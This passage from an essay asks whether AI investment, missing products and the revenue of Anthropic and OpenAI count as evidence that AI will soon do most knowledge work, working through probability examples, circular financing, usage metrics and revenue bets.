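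Her inference also depends on what else the programmers could be doing. Suppose a team could either build a dairy herd management program that earns $5 million a year or improve an advertising system enough to earn $50 million. A sensible firm would choose the advertising, and farmers would go without a program that would have made money. The missing program suggests that it would have been less profitable than the advertising work, but it does little to show that the AI couldn't build it.

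Cotra's reasoning, applied in reverse, implies that firms now spending hundreds of billions expect large returns. That seems right, but they can expect large returns without accepting the near-term claim. Amazon told investors that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would justify a lot of data centres even if AI never did most intellectual work. Fitzgerald, who counts executives' mentions of superintelligence when they present their results, found none from Amazon or Alphabet. Anthropic is more ambitious. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's stock-market filing to mean that its core business plan is for AI to help build better AI.

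Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at a price that valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). If investors want a return of 10% a year, the company would have to be worth about $2.4 trillion in five years. If a mature company is worth about five times its yearly revenue, that would take roughly $480 billion in revenue, which is 1.6% of knowledge workers' pay if they earn $30 trillion a year. An investor could therefore buy the shares while expecting AI to do only a small part of intellectual work in 2031. But a 10% chance of a $24 trillion company and a 90% chance of a worthless one would justify the same price, so the price doesn't show which of these forecasts investors hold.

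Firms may also spend because they are afraid of being left behind. MalwareTech's *Every Reason Why I Hate AI and You Should Too*, a 2025 essay by a security researcher who doubts that language models can reason, calls the spending a logical hedge. Losing $100 billion wouldn't ruin any of the big technology firms, and their rivals would have lost similar amounts. But if one firm built AI that surpassed people, the others could lose almost everything. If being left behind would cost a firm $2 trillion, spending $100 billion to prevent it is worthwhile if the chance of it happening exceeds 5%. If this is why firms are spending, the spending shows only that executives don't consider the chance of such AI negligible.

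The hedging explanation has become less convincing as the sums have grown. Amazon plans to spend more than twice that $100 billion in 2026 alone. At the same $2 trillion stake, a hedge of $220 billion makes sense only if the chance is above 11%, and Amazon expects to spend even more next year. Fear probably still explains part of the spending, but firms that are using up nearly all their spare cash presumably think the investment has a fair chance of paying off. (The essay also asked where all the major discoveries by language models were. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is one answer.)

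A more serious problem is that the firms' spending decisions are not independent evidence. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI lab, and the lab spends it all on that company's chips. The lab can report a large investment and the chip maker can report large sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything. Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and supply its computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy and lease at $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for computing, with about half due by the end of 2030. Cloud companies build partly because of these commitments, which Anthropic made because it expects its revenue to keep growing. If that expectation is wrong, several firms will be wrong for the same reason.

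In *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, Wang and Chen (2026) warn that circular financing may be built into the valuations of private AI labs, even those whose revenue is growing quickly. They also find that in some parts of the industry, capital spending has grown faster than the revenue it brings in.

Even a crash would be poor evidence against the near-term claim. Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of the industry, such as start-ups whose apps barely make money. They point out that web search and online shopping became central to the economy even though many internet companies of the late 1990s were hugely overvalued.

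### Marcus and DeepMind's losses

People have also tried to judge AI by how much money it loses. In 2019, the press reported that DeepMind had lost $572 million in a year and more than $1 billion over three years. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, discussed the losses in an essay for *Wired*, which *DeepMind Results Raise Questions* summarises. He accepted that the losses could be an investment in research, but suggested that the lack of a payoff meant DeepMind had bet on a dead end, deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards. Deep reinforcement learning had not produced general AI or self-driving cars, and he thought it was taking money away from better ideas.

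Some readers replied that Google had $120 billion in cash and could easily afford a long shot. Others said Marcus had ignored DeepMind's achievements, including its work on protein folding and on cooling data centres.

DeepMind's protein work turned out to matter most. In 2020 its AlphaFold program predicted the shapes of proteins far better than any earlier program, and in 2024 two of AlphaFold's developers shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. DeepMind reported its first profit for 2020, but its revenue came from other Alphabet companies, so the profit wasn't much of a market test either. In 2023 Alphabet merged DeepMind with Google's other main AI laboratory, and the combined laboratory now makes Gemini.

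Marcus's technical doubts have held up better than his reading of the accounts. The most general AI systems grew out of models that learned to predict text, which is quite different from learning to win at Go. But developers later used reinforcement learning to make ChatGPT follow instructions and to train "thinking" models, so it was not a dead end.

DeepMind's losses were almost no evidence either way, because Alphabet was rich enough to fund the research whether a great product was five years away or fifty. Alphabet's daily capital spending is now about as large as those losses.

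### When "nobody has tried" stops working

A product's absence is more informative when firms have spent money on a serious attempt to build it. In the earlier invented example, products had a 60% chance of still being missing if the near-term claim was true, and finding none lowered belief in the claim from 50% to 40%. Suppose instead that several firms have spent billions trying to build a product, and that it has only a 20% chance of being missing if the claim is true and an 80% chance if the claim is false.

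Imagine 200 possible worlds again, with the claim true in half of them. The product is missing in 20 of the worlds where the claim is true and in 80 of the worlds where it is false. If the product fails to appear, the claim is true in 20 of the 100 worlds that remain, so belief falls from 50% to 20%. If the product does appear, belief rises to 80%, as in the earlier example. An absence, however, now lowers belief by 30 points instead of 10.

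The second guess, the chance that the product appears even if the claim is false, deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because money helps firms finish products even when AI is nowhere near doing most intellectual work. The table varies this chance and keeps the chance that the product appears if the claim is true at 80%.

| Chance that the product appears even if the claim is false | Belief if it stays missing | Belief if it appears |
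|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 80% |
| 40% | 25% | 67% |
| 60% | 33% | 57% |
| 80% | 50% | 50% |

Using spending this way requires naming the product first. An agent that takes over a bookkeeper's whole job, with nobody checking its work, probably belongs in the top row. A photo editor that shortens hair belongs in the bottom row, since well-funded firms would very likely have built one by now in either case.

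The money also has to have been spent on the product in question. Nobody has spent billions on Slatton's flashcard extension, so "nobody has tried" could still explain why it doesn't exist. Home assistants were a better test, because Amazon, Google and Apple clearly did try.

The spending boom can keep a consumer product off the market. When computing is scarce, chips used to make free videos can't serve paying businesses. OpenAI reportedly closed Sora for this kind of reason. Wallstreetcn's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), an article on why Anthropic seems indifferent to ordinary users, argues that the company directs its scarce computing to business customers because they spend much more.

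Spending on AI also takes time to produce products. Meta has agreed to lease two large data centres, one in Texas from 2028 and one in Louisiana from 2029. Products that need those data centres can't be overdue in 2026, however much Meta has already promised to spend.

### Pushed features and paying customers

A firm that has spent billions on AI has an incentive to show that people use it, and it can produce impressive usage figures fairly easily. If it adds an AI button to a program with 400 million users, and 5% of them press it each month out of curiosity or by mistake, it can announce 20 million monthly AI users. MalwareTech complains that companies everywhere are adding half-finished chatbots to their products, though this is one critic's impression and not a measurement.

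Features like these would appear whether the models were excellent or mediocre, so they are very weak evidence of progress. They can also make AI seem less capable than it is, because an unwanted button in a spreadsheet reflects what the company most wanted to promote, which may be much worse than what its best model can do.

Using an AI product more strongly suggests that people value it when they chose it, and more strongly still when they pay for it. Most US adults read Google's AI summaries, but Google put the summaries at the top of the search results page. Amazon includes Alexa+ in Prime, so members pay for it whether or not they want it. A person who takes out a separate subscription to a chatbot has more clearly chosen to pay for it.

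Business payments are harder to interpret, since an employer may buy AI out of the same fear that drives the technology firms and then tell its staff to use it. Changes in spending after the first purchase are more informative. Net revenue retention compares what a group of customers pay now with what the same group paid a year earlier. Wallstreetcn reports that Anthropic's, which leaves out individual subscribers, was about 900% at the end of September, meaning that customers from the year before were paying about nine times as much in total. Small trials that grew into normal use could explain much of this increase, but firms rarely expand a trial that far if the product is useless to them.

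### Who pays OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Companies often quote annualised revenue, which is roughly what they would take in over a year at their current pace. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that this figure was about $50 billion and hadn't risen in two months, and that the quarter was running almost 20% below OpenAI's projections. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, had reported nearly $70 billion in September. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, attributes the difference partly to accounting. OpenAI is still far from profitable, and its losses are growing, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted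 losses widen*.

Anthropic is now larger by revenue. It took in $16.8 billion in the same quarter and made a profit on an adjusted basis, according to *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026). By the end of October its annualised revenue was about $81 billion. The two companies count revenue differently, so their combined total of $131 billion is rough.

Consumers account for less than a third of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue. Subscriptions brought in about 20% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and that includes company plans, so individuals must have paid less than a fifth. The rest came from customers who pay by usage. Businesses' share of OpenAI's revenue passed half in the third quarter. If those shares still hold, consumers account for at most $16 billion of Anthropic's annualised revenue and $25 billion of OpenAI's,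 or about 31% of the two companies' total. Anthropic records the cost of serving free users as a sales and marketing expense.

Neither company's reported figures fully separate coding from other work, but Anthropic's filing contains a strong hint about the split. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that users on Anthropic's Enterprise plan who don't use Claude Code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. Wallstreetcn adds that the heaviest-spending 5% of those who do use it cost about 20 times as much, or up to roughly $1,500 a month.

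The four large firms' capital spending is harder to divide between business and consumer uses, because the same data centre can serve both. Most of Amazon's spending is for its cloud business, which sells mainly to other organisations. Meta is the clearest case of a firm building for consumers. It told investors that its assistant, Muse, needs a lot of computing power, and that the company expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

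Most of the results of this spending therefore don't show up on people's phones. A software company's bill for coding agents could multiply while consumers saw almost no change.

### Whether the revenue supports the near-term claim

In an online debate in the spring of 2026, one writer argued that revenue was the best evidence for the near-term claim because it required the fewest theoretical assumptions. People might be wrong about the value of a share, the writer reasoned, but it would be odd if customers who used AI every day were badly wrong about whether it was useful. The writer added that anyone who thought powerful AI was a long way off had to expect revenue growth to slow dramatically, and should explain why.

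A sceptic replied that narrow AI can make a lot of money too, and that growth doesn't show a company will invent general AI, since sandwich chains also grow. The sceptic then extrapolated Anthropic's annualised revenue, which had grown about 300-fold in three years, from $100 million to $30 billion. At that rate it would reach $9 trillion in another three years and $2.7 quadrillion in six, about 24 times world output. The growth has to slow at some point, and a chart of past revenue can't show when.

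Others replied that the trend did not have to be extrapolated indefinitely. One estimated that knowledge work costs $35 trillion a year worldwide, and that AI is worth about six times what customers pay for it. On those estimates, AI could replace all knowledge work for about $6 trillion in annual revenue, and even $1–3 trillion, if still growing strongly, would be fairly strong evidence that general AI had arrived or was close. This argument is better than the extrapolation because it specifies a level of revenue that narrow AI would struggle to reach. But the multiple of six is a guess, and the conclusion depends heavily on it.

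The sceptic offered two bets: that Anthropic would not reach $125 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and that it would not reach $200 billion by 1 June 2027. The first looks fairly safe for the sceptic, since revenue would have to rise by more than half in the last two months of the year. But the $125 billion figure came from extending the past trend, which would have put revenue at about $91 billion at the end of October, and actual revenue was only about a tenth lower. The second bet is close. If revenue keeps growing at 45% a quarter, which Mowshowitz gives as the third-quarter rate and calls disappointing, it will be about $193 billion on 1 June.

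Revenue growth has weakened one argument against the near-term claim. In 2025 Patel thought AI companies earned about one ten-thousandth of what knowledge workers do, and took this as a sign that the models lacked essential abilities. Revenue is now $131 billion and pay is $30 trillion, a ratio of about 1 to 230. Revenue would match pay in about five years if it tripled every year, or about eight if it doubled. Both are within the claim's ten years, so the disagreement is about whether the growth will last. It may not last, and OpenAI's revenue has already stayed flat for two months.

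Much of the spending on AI seems to be for programming, where a computer can catch many of the mistakes, which is a reason for caution about what the spending shows. One commenter suggested that today's sort of AI could drive a lot of economic growth even if progress towards general AI stalled. An employer that pays an office worker $5,000 a month and less than $75 for the worker's AI is buying a tool for the worker rather than a replacement. Competition could keep the price of AI low even after it became able to do the whole job, so a small bill doesn't prove that the AI can do little. But if the near-term claim is right, spending on AI for work other than programming should start to grow much faster than it has so far, either because firms spend more per user or because they run agents that no employee is using.
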